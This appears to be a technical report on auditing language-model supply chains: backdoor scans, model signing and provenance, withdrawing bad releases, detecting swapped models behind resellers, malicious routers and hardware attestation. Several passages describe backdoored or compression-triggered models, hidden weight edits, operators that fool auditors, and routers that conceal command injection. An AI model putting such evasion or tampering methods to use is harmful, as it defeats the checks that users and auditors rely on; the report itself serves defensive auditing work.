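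False alarms from Microsoft's scanner would be fairly easy to check, because it reports the suspected trigger string. A person can type the string in and see whether it sets off the hidden behaviour. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 alarms would take 250 hours. A second, equally accurate scanner would cut the false alarms to about 10 and keep about eight of the nine real finds, but only if the two scanners' errors were independent. Two scanners that both rely on memorised text would tend to miss the same backdoors.

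The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption, and the real rate could be much higher. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but if its true rate were 20%, it would still have about a 5.5% chance (0.8^13) of raising none. The test can therefore rule out only rates much above 20%. At 20%, the hub would get about 20,000 false alarms. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the scanner would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

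### What an auditor can say about a model that passes

No combination of these tests entitles an auditor to call a model safe or free of backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". An auditor can say what they tested, how they tested it, and what those tests would probably have found. For a hospital's letter-drafting model, that might read:

> We tested the file with the fingerprint given below, using its own chat template and recommended settings. We sent it 3,000 requests typical of the hospital's work and saw no harmful or misleading answers. If at least one in 1,000 such requests produced a harmful or misleading answer that we could recognise, we had at least a 95% chance of seeing one. A scan for backdoor triggers found none. In published tests, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with one type of backdoor, but nobody has established how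 well it finds other types. We did not see the training data or test the model with tools.

The 3,000 requests support a claim about ordinary use only. They provide hardly any evidence about a trigger that an attacker chose because it doesn't come up in ordinary use. The statement therefore reports the scan and its record separately, so that readers don't apply the 95% to backdoors in general.

The last sentence of the statement matters because the hospital might later connect the model to its email system. Matsuoka argues that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside an agent, where tools, stored memory and the documents it reads can all supply a trigger. The result also applies only to the file with that fingerprint. If someone compresses the model again, changes its template or adds an adapter, the auditor has to repeat at least the tests that the change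 could affect.

An auditor who does find something should be just as careful about the cause. In the Chinese model that ranked politically sensitive subjects first, Haselhorst and colleagues could tell that the difference arose after the base model's original training, but not whether the developer had put it there on purpose. For example, an auditor can report that a model recommends a supplier in 60% of answers and its base does so in 50%, which others can check, but would need separate evidence to call the difference tampering.

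## Signing, updating and withdrawing a release

An audit result holds only for the exact files the auditor tested, so the report should identify those files by their fingerprints rather than by the model's name, which the publisher can reuse for new files. If the publisher also signs the fingerprints, anyone who downloads the model later can check that they have the same files.

### Signing a model, step by step

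*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Signing begins with computing a fingerprint of every file in the release, usually with SHA-256. This formula turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code.

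The fingerprints have to cover the chat template and settings as well as the weights. A GGUF file contains the template, so one fingerprint covers everything. When the template is a separate file, publishers often leave it out of the fingerprints. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that signing the whole release would have stopped the attack it describes, but that publishers on open hubs rarely sign whole releases.

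The signing software then writes the file names and fingerprints into a list. The list has its own fingerprint, which changes if any file does, so an auditor can identify a release of 30 files by that one fingerprint.

Next, the publisher signs the list. Traditionally, the publisher signs with a private key, which it has to keep secret for years, and others check the signature with a public key. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, removes the need for a long-lived key. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a certificate that soon expires. Sigstore records the signature in a public log.

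The publisher uploads the signature as a separate file beside the model. Before loading the model, the user's software recalculates the fingerprints, compares them with the list and checks the signature. The user also has to state whose signature they expect, as in the example command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. A check that accepted any signer would have passed the fake Privacy Filter if the fake's publisher had signed it. As with the account name, the user should get the expected identity from the developer's own website.

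The software should refuse to load a model if its signature is missing. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature, so a check that only warns about a missing one gives no protection.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular login or key signed the list, and that the files haven't changed since. It doesn't prove that the model is safe or the publisher honest. Mir2k could have put a valid signature on its models when they already contained the Windows malware.

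A signature does not prove that the signer made the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* uses a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue, NGC, as an example of signing. Users who check such a copy against NVIDIA's certificate learn that NVIDIA published it, but they have to trust NVIDIA that it matches Meta's release.

Signatures are most useful against changes made after signing. If a publisher signs a model before uploading it, someone who breaks into the hub can't alter the files without invalidating the signature. An intruder who steals the publisher's login can make new valid signatures, but with Sigstore the publisher can search the public log for signatures it didn't make.

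Kliukovkin notes that anything the publisher has ever signed will still pass the signature check, so an attacker could replace the current model with an earlier one that has a known fault. The user's software therefore has to check for the expected version as well as the signer, most simply by comparing the list's fingerprint with the one in the audit report.

The auditor can sign that report. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) proposes signed claims about a model's integrity, origin and changes, and leaves the model's user to decide which claims to trust. An audit result could be another such claim. A hospital could then set its software to load only releases signed by both the fine-tuner and an auditor it has chosen. This would control what runs on the hospital's own machines, but to find out what a remote host runs, the hospital would need attestation or tests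 of the service itself.

### Records of origin

A signature identifies the last person to vouch for the files. To trace the model further back, an auditor needs a record of each earlier step, with fingerprints of its inputs and outputs. The chain of records is intact if the output fingerprint from each step matches the input fingerprint of the next.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What else to record |
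|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Base model, training data | Adapter | Training settings and software |
| Merging | Base model, adapter | Full weights | Software version |
| Compression | Full weights, template, calibration file | GGUF file | Software version, compiler settings, precision of each table of weights |

Software developers already have a format for such records, called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what a record contains: who or what did the build, the instructions and settings, and fingerprints of everything the build depended on. Liu and Tsai think SLSA can include the details a compressed model needs, but it doesn't require them. Sharif has drafted an internet standard for signing training-data records and both full-precision and compressed weights, but the draft is still an individual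 proposal.

A component list is simpler. It names the parts of a product, such as the base model, adapter and template, but doesn't show how they were combined. It is mainly useful later, when someone discovers a bad model and a company needs to know which of its products contain it.

*modelDNA* (2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face don't document which model they came from. For the rest, the information is almost entirely self-reported by the publisher.

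### When a volunteer compresses the model

The chain usually breaks at compression, because the fine-tuner's signature doesn't cover the volunteer's GGUF file. The volunteer could sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest volunteer could also put a valid signature on a backdoored file. The signature would show who published the file, but not that it was made from the fine-tuner's weights.

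An auditor can connect a compressed model to the original weights by compressing those weights again and checking whether the result is identical. This kind of check can work on a large scale, as it has for ordinary software. In tests, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, have produced the same bytes when rebuilt independently.

Liu and Tsai found that up to 148 of 198 popular GGUF model repositories had obtainable source weights and calibration data, but only 19 named the version of the compression software. They tried to rebuild eight of bartowski's files, but the published information alone was enough for only one. For several of the others, the model page gave a general compression type but not the higher precision bartowski had chosen for particular tables.

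The calibration file, which lists the weights that matter most, was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same sample text, but none of the 186 entries matched the original exactly, and compressing the model with their version changed 141 of its 335 tables. The repackager therefore has to publish the original calibration file with its fingerprint.

A near match isn't good enough, because an attacker can disguise changes to a model as the small differences that normally occur between machines. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small, random changes could pass as rounding differences in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. An attacker who chooses the changes carefully needs far fewer. By altering the numbers for a single word, the researchers made a model answer that the opposite of hot is "hot", and none of their three statistical checks detected the change.

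One compiler setting removes most of the differences that tampering didn't cause. With it, files in all four compression types tested came out identical on two kinds of processor, with no measurable loss of quality. As of September 2026, the developers of llama.cpp, the main software for making GGUF files, hadn't accepted a proposal to adopt the setting. If they do, a few volunteers could rebuild popular files and publish whether the results match, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to.

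An exact match shows only that the repackager compressed the weights honestly. Liu and Tsai cite an attack called Mind the Gap, in which a publisher prepares a full-precision model that behaves normally until someone compresses it. An honest repackager would produce the harmful version without knowing it, and a rebuild would match. This is another reason to test the exact file that users will get.

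### How many publishers sign their models

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found signatures on about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes uploaded to Hugging Face, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The count covers 2023, before the OpenSSF standard existed. There doesn't appear to be a newer count, or any count of how many developers sign.

NVIDIA, the clearest case of a large publisher that signs its models, says it has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025, though its security documentation describes complete coverage as an eventual goal. HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, says Google's Kaggle is also adopting it. Most of the models in this report's examples, however, come from a hub where signing is optional.

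Requiring signatures greatly increases the share of files that are signed. Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires them, had signatures on 97.1% of its files in 2023, while none of the other three sites in the study reached 2%. But only 72.9% of Maven's signatures were valid, and nearly all the failures involved expired, missing or faulty keys. Sigstore avoids many of these key problems by using short-lived certificates.

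Models also pass between more parties than most software does, and each change requires a new signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to sign and check the largest models at every stage. Speed matters less for a single download. Kliukovkin found that calculating fingerprints while a 140-gigabyte model downloaded added less than 0.1% to the time. Calculating them afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read the whole model again. The test used a fairly slow disk, so the added time could be more noticeable on faster equipment.

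Signing also helps only if someone checks the signature. Kliukovkin reports that checking a signature before a server loads a model is still manual, and the paper's automatic check is only a proposal. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 1,156 program files that used models with security warnings. None of the common coding patterns they found included a check of where the model came from.

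### Which updates need a new audit

When a publisher releases an update, the auditor can compare the old and new lists of fingerprints to see which files changed. A GGUF file holds the template, settings and tables of weights together, so any change alters the fingerprint of the whole file, and the auditor has to compare each part separately. They can then decide which parts of the audit to repeat.

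| What changed | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|
| Description only | Read it for new instructions, such as a script to run |
| Recommended settings | Safety tests and comparison with the previous version |
| Chat template | Template check, safety tests and tests with tools |
| Program code | Code review and loading in isolation |
| Compression | File checks and all tests of the finished model |
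| Adapter, training or edited weights | Everything, including the training data |
| The app's system prompt, tools or stored memory | Tests inside the app |

Users should stay on the audited version until the auditor has checked the new one. Software that requests a model from Hugging Face by name normally gets the latest files, including any bad update, such as Mir2k's. Requesting one exact revision prevents this. Also recording the files' fingerprints protects the user if the hub or a mirror supplies the wrong files.

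Someone who stays on one version of a model stops receiving repairs, so they need to follow the publisher's security notices and have an earlier audited version ready in case they must quickly stop using the current one. Otherwise, a known backdoor could keep running for years.

### Withdrawing a bad version

A hub can stop new downloads by disabling a model's page, but this doesn't affect copies people already have. Nguyen and colleagues tracked 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged. Of these, 3,757 (22.1%) still appeared in public code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects. The flagged models also appeared in 1,239 apps on Hugging Face and had 419 fine-tuned descendants.

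Many of the warnings behind these figures concern file formats that could run harmful code, and the model with the most references is one that Hugging Face uses for testing, so the figures don't mean that thousands of projects were under attack. But they do show that warnings often fail to reach developers who use a flagged model. One flagged model that classifies the sentiment of text appeared in 449 projects and 82 apps, and only four of its 24 descendants had moved to a safer file format. The warning stayed on the original model's page, and developers whose programs download the model automatically have no reason to visit that page.

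The count of descendants is probably too low, because it relies on publishers naming the model they started from. If only 40% do, the true number could be around 1,000.

Anyone can download a public model without an account, so a hub won't have a complete list of people to contact when it withdraws one. It should therefore replace the model's page with a notice instead of deleting it. The notice should give the fingerprints of the bad files, the dates they were available and the reason for withdrawal. The hub can also send the notice to the owners of apps and models that declare a connection to the withdrawn model, and its download software can display it to anyone who requests that model. The hub should also retire the model's name. Otherwise, someone could publish a new model under that name, and it would reach every program that still requests the old one.

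A host can compare the published fingerprints with the files on its servers, stop serving any that match, and tell customers when those files were in use. The app's operator then has to work out which users received answers from the bad version, which it can do only if it logged the version behind each answer. What the operator tells those users depends on the harm. If an agent leaked credentials, users need to change their passwords, because removing the model won't undo the leak. If a hospital's model made errors in discharge letters, staff need a list of the letters to check.

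Copies elsewhere are harder to find. A fingerprint search can find exact copies on other hubs but not recompressed ones, because recompression changes the fingerprint. *modelDNA* describes a tool that samples weights to look for signs that models are related, reading only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model. This could help hubs search for relatives of a withdrawn model, though *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists tracing models and their modifications as an unsolved problem.

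Nobody can recall a model file from a private laptop, but desktop apps such as LM Studio could warn people before loading a withdrawn model, without reporting what they run. The app would download a signed list of withdrawn models' fingerprints and check each model against it locally. The list would need to include fingerprints of known recompressed copies, and it would never reach a computer that stays offline.

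## Checking which model a third-party interface serves

People who use a model through an app or API do not have the model file, so they cannot compare its fingerprint with the one in the audit report. An operator may download the file that the auditor cleared and still serve users something else.

An operator can swap the model for another, compress it, change the system prompt, or rewrite the model's answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a smaller or compressed model needs less memory and computing time, but the operator can charge the same price for it. Some swaps happen for operational reasons, such as when a host sends overflow traffic to a similar model because the requested one is busy.

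### Unofficial resellers

Unofficial resellers serve people in countries where the large AI companies don't sell API access, as well as the many researchers and students who find the official prices too high. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow APIs" for services that sell access on their own account, bypass the official regional limits and don't disclose where they get the model. The term excludes routers that publish their routing, such as OpenRouter.

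The team searched the code that accompanies research papers and found the addresses of 17 such services across 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

The team tested three of the services in depth between September and December 2025. It bought access to the same eight models from each service and compared the resulting 24 endpoints (an endpoint is the address at which a service offers one model) with the official versions. The worst results came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the official version got 83.82% right, while the resold versions averaged 36.95%. On a legal test, the resold versions scored 40 to 43 percentage points below the official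 one.

The resold Gemini also gave less harmful answers than the official one when the researchers tried to get around the models' refusals. On one set of requests, the official version scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold versions scored about 0.67. A safety researcher who relied on a reseller would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it is.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to identify the models with LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a set of chosen questions and matches the answers against a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one on sale, and another three matched the right model but less closely than they should have. One service's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, although the service charged 9% more than OpenAI does for the real one. Two services sold DeepSeek's reasoning model but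 appeared to supply the non-reasoning version. The team found no link between price and lost accuracy, though with only 24 endpoints it could have detected only a strong one.

### What a failed fingerprint does and doesn't prove

Errors in the test can't explain 11 failures. The team also ran LLMmap on six of its own endpoints, where it knew which model each served. The tool wrongly flagged a correctly labeled endpoint 3% of the time and missed a swap 5% of the time. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 correctly labeled endpoints would produce about one false alarm at most.

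LLMmap can correctly detect that a model has been substituted but misidentify the substitute. It matched the "GPT-5" from two of the services to GLM-4 9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. But the models from these services scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4 9B is unlikely to come that close, so the substitute was probably a stronger model.

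Even a correct match doesn't show who swapped the model or why. A reseller may buy access from another reseller without knowing which model it is passing on, or someone may have typed the wrong model name into a settings file. Two services answered requests for Gemini 2.0 Flash with what appeared to be the newer 2.5 Flash. This might have been an undocumented upgrade, although one of the two charged about seven times the official price. Zhang and colleagues call such an offer a deceptive claim because the evidence contradicts the label, but they state that this doesn't establish what the operator intended.

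A test can report a substitution even when nobody has swapped the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a different system prompt or temperature can change a model's answers enough to cause this error in some tests. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that a provider's routine operations can alter an endpoint that the provider still considers the same model. An auditor who finds any difference needs separate evidence, such as the operator's logs, invoices or messages, before calling it fraud.

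Passing a fingerprint test can also be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose medical accuracy more than halved, matched its own fingerprint at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. If so, the resellers labeled the model correctly but delivered much worse performance than the official service. The auditor therefore has to test the model's performance as well as its identity.

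### How identity tests work

Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. Cai and colleagues gave three models a system prompt that identified them as Llama, and their answers matched the prompt most of the time. Without that prompt, the models could usually name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about their own size or compression were right.

Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either. The team asked 100 questions with random word choice turned off, and no host's answers ever exactly matched those from a local copy. Rounding differences between machines can change one word, which alters everything that follows.

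Identity tests therefore compare many answers at once. One of the best known, model equality testing, starts with a pile of answers from the endpoint and another from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token, and then calculates:

D = (average match within pile A) + (average match within pile B) − 2 × (average match between the piles)

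If both piles came from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. Suppose answers within each pile match at 20 positions on average, but answers from different piles match at only 14. Then D is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. To find out whether a D of 12 could be due to chance, the auditor mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two piles, recalculates D, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a D of 12 or more, the auditor flags the endpoint.

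*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the researchers who introduced this test found deviations from the original weights in a third of the Llama endpoints they audited. The paper proposes a cheaper test that needs only one token per answer. When asked for a random number, a language model returns some numbers more often than others. Which numbers it returns most often varies by model, so the pattern helps to identify the model.

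These tests are much better at detecting a different model than a compressed copy of the right one. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, but classifiers trained the same way did no better than chance at telling a compressed model's answers from the original's. Model equality testing flagged a compressed version of a smaller model less than 20% of the time. It worked better on a larger model, but did no better than chance when the researchers mixed the answers so that one in five came from the compressed version.

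Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. They give more information than the text alone, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available without special hardware. But the auditor needs their own copy of the weights for comparison, and the operator can stop providing log probabilities. In March 2025, four of the 11 companies in the team's survey didn't offer them.

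### How many questions an auditor needs

The Gemini results show how much depends on the share of requests that the operator swaps. Suppose the real model gets 84% of medical questions right and the substitute 37%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the swap, the number of questions for each endpoint is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the official endpoint's accuracy, p₂ is the suspect endpoint's, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. If the operator swaps every request, p₂ is 0.37 and n is about 13. If it swaps one request in ten, p₂ is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.37, or 0.793. The gap shrinks from 47 percentage points to 4.7, and n rises to about 1,100.

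| Share of requests swapped | Accuracy the auditor would measure | Questions for each endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 13 |
| Half | 60.5% | 53 |
| One in five | 74.6% | 290 |
| One in ten | 79.3% | 1,100 |
| One in 100 | 83.5% | 97,000 |

The number of answers an auditor needs also depends on the choice of questions. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tests on GPT-4o mini and its apparent substitute, Qwen2.5 7B. The models scored 44.6% and 42.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, so an auditor would need nearly 14,000 answers from each endpoint to detect a complete swap. On AIME, the models scored 14.4% and 3.3%, and about 100 answers from each endpoint would be enough.

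Marking answers right or wrong also discards most of the information in them. In *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the auditor scores each answer by how likely the claimed model was to write it. Using a few hundred requests, the test detected when a different model answered one in ten. This cost cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. The test also stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 tested endpoints that served the claimed model. As with log probabilities, the auditor has to run the claimed model locally, so the method suits an open-weight model such as Hermes 4 better than a closed one such as GPT-5.

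An operator can try to pass an audit by recognising the auditor. For example, it could send public benchmark questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. The auditor should therefore write new questions that resemble the users' own and send them from an ordinary account at different times of day. Single questions aren't enough if users hold long conversations, because *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that identity tests become less reliable when the model changes mid-conversation.

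Because an operator can switch models at any time, Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a short identity test every day or every few thousand requests. At LLMmap's 3% false-alarm rate, an endpoint that always serves the advertised model would have a 60% chance of failing at least one of 30 daily tests, if the errors were independent. One failure is therefore a reason to test again with new questions before accusing anyone.

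For a fine-tuned model, the auditor usually has to build the reference, since a public database is unlikely to include a hospital's letter-drafting model. The auditor can run the audited file on their own machine, using the host's declared template and settings, and compare its answers with the host's. This can reveal that a host has loaded the base model by mistake. But a backdoored copy of the audited model could pass every identity test, because its answers might differ only when the trigger appears.

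### Routers that rewrite answers

A router can do harm even when it connects to the right model, because it handles every request and answer as plain text. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers to see how many abuse this access. They bought access to 28 on online marketplaces and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a software agent through each router in an isolated environment, let it carry out every command that came back, and watched what happened.

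Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into the agent's commands. The team also exposed planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service to routers, and someone used the credentials exposed to 17 free routers. One free router drained a planted cryptocurrency wallet. The wallet held less than $50, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a detailed account of the study.

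These are probably undercounts for the routers in the sample. Two of the nine hid their attacks. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking their user, and only on certain kinds of software project. Other routers may have attacked only under conditions that the team never met. A router that copied the credentials and kept them for later would also have appeared harmless.

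The figures are weak evidence about routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it excluded services for large companies. With only 28 paid routers in the sample, finding one bad one is consistent with a true rate from below 1% to about 18%.

Choosing an honest router isn't always enough. Crosley describes a chain in which a reseller buys from an aggregator, which buys from another router, which passes the request to a host. The customer chooses only the reseller, but each of the others can also read and change everything that passes through it. To see how easily traffic reaches untrustworthy routers, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoys. Strangers built them into working services, and the decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and received 99 credentials from 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent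 was running commands without asking for approval.

The team tested three defences that a customer can install without help from the router or the model's provider.

| Defence | What it stopped or flagged | Harmless commands it flagged | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block downloads and software packages that aren't on an approved list | All the altered commands in the main test | 1.0% | Failed every time against an attacker who planned for it |
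| Flag commands that look unusual | 89% of plain alterations, about half of the disguised ones | 6.7% | Misses alterations that look ordinary |
| Keep a log of every request and answer | None | None | Helps only after an attack |

All of these figures come from the researchers' own artificial examples, so the defences may do worse against real attackers. The approved list is still worth having because it stops crude attacks and adds little overhead. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four popular coding agents and found that none could stop a router's altered answers without added defences. Approved lists and a second model that reviewed each answer helped only partly.

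A company can run its own router instead, but it then has to keep the software up to date. Crosley reports that LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, had a flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send the company's API keys to an address the user chose. The developers released the first fixes in August 2026.

None of these measures can prove that a command is the one the model produced. The customer needs evidence from the model's provider or from the hardware to prove that.

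### Answers signed by the model's provider

Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their answers, much as mail servers sign email so that the recipient can detect changes. According to Crosley, the signature would cover the model's name, the tool the model selects, the exact instructions for that tool, the reason the answer ended, and a random number that the customer's software sent with the request. The software would check the signature before carrying out any command. The random number would prevent a router from reusing an old signed answer.

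A valid signature would prove that the provider issued this command, under this model name, in reply to this request. A router could still block the command but couldn't change it without the customer noticing. The signature wouldn't prove that the provider ran the model it named, because a provider that secretly served a cheaper model could sign those answers too. The list also doesn't include ordinary text, so a router could still slant a recommendation unless providers signed text too. Signing also wouldn't protect passwords and documents, because the router reads them on their way to the model, before anything is signed.

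Signing answers should add little computation, since a signature takes far less work than generating an answer. Getting everyone to adopt it is harder, because providers would have to offer signatures, agents would have to check them, and routers that convert answers between formats would have to pass on the signed original. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that offered such signatures when they published in April 2026.

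### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors and graphics chips can run software in an isolated area that the machine's own administrator can't read or alter. With attestation, a host uses this hardware to show a remote customer what it is running:

1. The host loads the serving software and the model into the isolated area.
2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of what the host has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
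3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.
4. If they match, it sends the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the isolated area.

The signed statement also contains a random number from the customer, so the host can't reuse an old statement. It includes the key for the encrypted connection as well, so the host can't attest one machine and send the request to another.

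This is the only method here that could connect a rented model to an audited file, but the fingerprint has to cover the whole release, as with signing. If it covers only the serving software, the operator can load any model and still pass. The customer also needs to get the expected fingerprint from someone other than the host, such as the auditor.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 chip. With 64 requests running at once, total output fell by about 3%, and the wait for the first token rose by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, output fell by about 15%. For a busy host that charges by the token, the 3% drop is the one that affects income. The test didn't cover larger models spread over several chips. Hosts also need recent hardware, as well as software that outsiders can inspect, and they have little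 reason to pay for either until customers ask.

Attestation identifies the model but doesn't make it safe. If the auditor missed a backdoor, the host will still serve the model containing it. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers who have physical access to the chip or can observe it indirectly can sometimes extract secrets from it. The guarantee covers only the attested machine, so an app or router outside it can still rewrite the answers.

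Xie and colleagues built a router protected by the same hardware. Only 851 lines of its code handle the customer's text, and all of them run inside the isolated area. The customer's software sends nothing until it has checked the fingerprint. The router adds about six milliseconds to each request, and in tests it blocked the kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues described. Its operator can still see the length and timing of each message, the number of tokens and which provider receives it. The design also assumes that the provider is honest, so the customer can confirm that the answer arrived unchanged but not which model wrote it.

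Researchers are also working on ways to prove mathematically that a host ran the right computation, without special hardware. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an auditing system of this kind that keeps the provider's model secret. It also describes how a host could serve the right model but bill for more tokens than it used, a fraud that no test of the answers can detect.

### When the operator changes the system prompt

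In the clearest public case of tampering by an operator, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of the Grok chatbot on X in the early hours of 14 May 2025. The case did not involve a swapped model or a router. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa even when users had asked about something else.

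In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI called this an "unauthorised modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies. The company said that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process, but it didn't say who that was, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). No outside investigator appears to have confirmed xAI's account. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had explained a similar incident that February in the same way.

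An audit of Grok's weights on 13 May would have been just as accurate on 15 May, because a new prompt doesn't change the weights. An identity test might have detected a change in the answers, but it would still have identified the model as Grok. Users noticed because the new prompt made Grok bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations. They would have been much less likely to notice a slant that appeared only when people asked about that subject.

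xAI promised tighter review and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Publication lets outsiders criticise a prompt, but they still have to take the company's word that the published version is the one in use. It also doesn't guarantee a good prompt. In July 2025 xAI removed another instruction after Grok had started calling itself "MechaHitler", as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported.

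An auditor can check whether an app uses its declared prompt by sending the same questions to the app and to the same model through its API with that prompt, then comparing the answers. Detecting a small bias in the advice takes thousands of answers. Attestation could confirm which prompt the app uses if the operator kept the prompt inside the isolated area and included it in the fingerprint. Any change to the prompt would then change the fingerprint, and the customer's software would not connect until someone had reviewed the new prompt. An operator that doesn't want to publish its prompt could show it to the auditor and publish only the fingerprint.

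## What the law requires of each party

The EU's AI Act does not require an independent audit of an ordinary fine-tuned model before release, and the best-known American state laws on advanced AI don't apply to most fine-tuners. The closest requirement is a check that the AI Act will make mandatory for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from December 2027. In most of those cases, the company will be able to do the check itself.

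More general laws already apply. Someone who hides a harmful change in a model may violate laws against misleading customers or breaking into computers, and a company that sells an unsafe product may have to pay for injuries the product causes. The table covers the EU rules, which are the most detailed.

| Party | In force in December 2026 | Starting later |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner | Ban on seriously harmful manipulation; documentation and copyright duties, but normally only after a very large modification; liability for injuries if it supplies the model commercially | High-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
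| Hub | Handle reports of illegal uploads and explain removals | No general duty to inspect models |
| Host | Describe its service honestly to consumers | Written agreements with makers of high-risk systems |
| Interface operator | Tell users they are dealing with an AI; give consumers the service it promised; liability for injuries | High-risk rules; full security rules for software products, in December 2027 |

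### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and for AI systems, the finished products built on them. The European Commission says the model rules apply only to the "provider". The provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and first supplies it commercially in the EU under their own name. A free download can count as commercial supply, and the provider can be based anywhere.

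Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The main indicator is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust the weights. The fine-tuner's compute has to be more than a third of what the original model took. For a typical language model, the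 guidelines estimate it as:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 60 million tokens therefore takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the developer trained the base model on 18 trillion tokens, the original training took about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or about 2.5 × 10²³. The fine-tuner would have to use about 100,000 times as much compute to reach it.

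The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. The fine-tuner would reach the threshold only by training on 6 trillion tokens. Even Hermes 4 14B falls well short of its threshold. Alibaba trained the base model on about 36 trillion tokens, so one pass through Nous Research's 60 billion fine-tuning tokens is one two-hundredth of the resulting threshold.

A fine-tuner may have no way to know or estimate the original compute. In that case the European Commission (2025) substitutes a fixed figure:

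- for a model with systemic risk, a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²²

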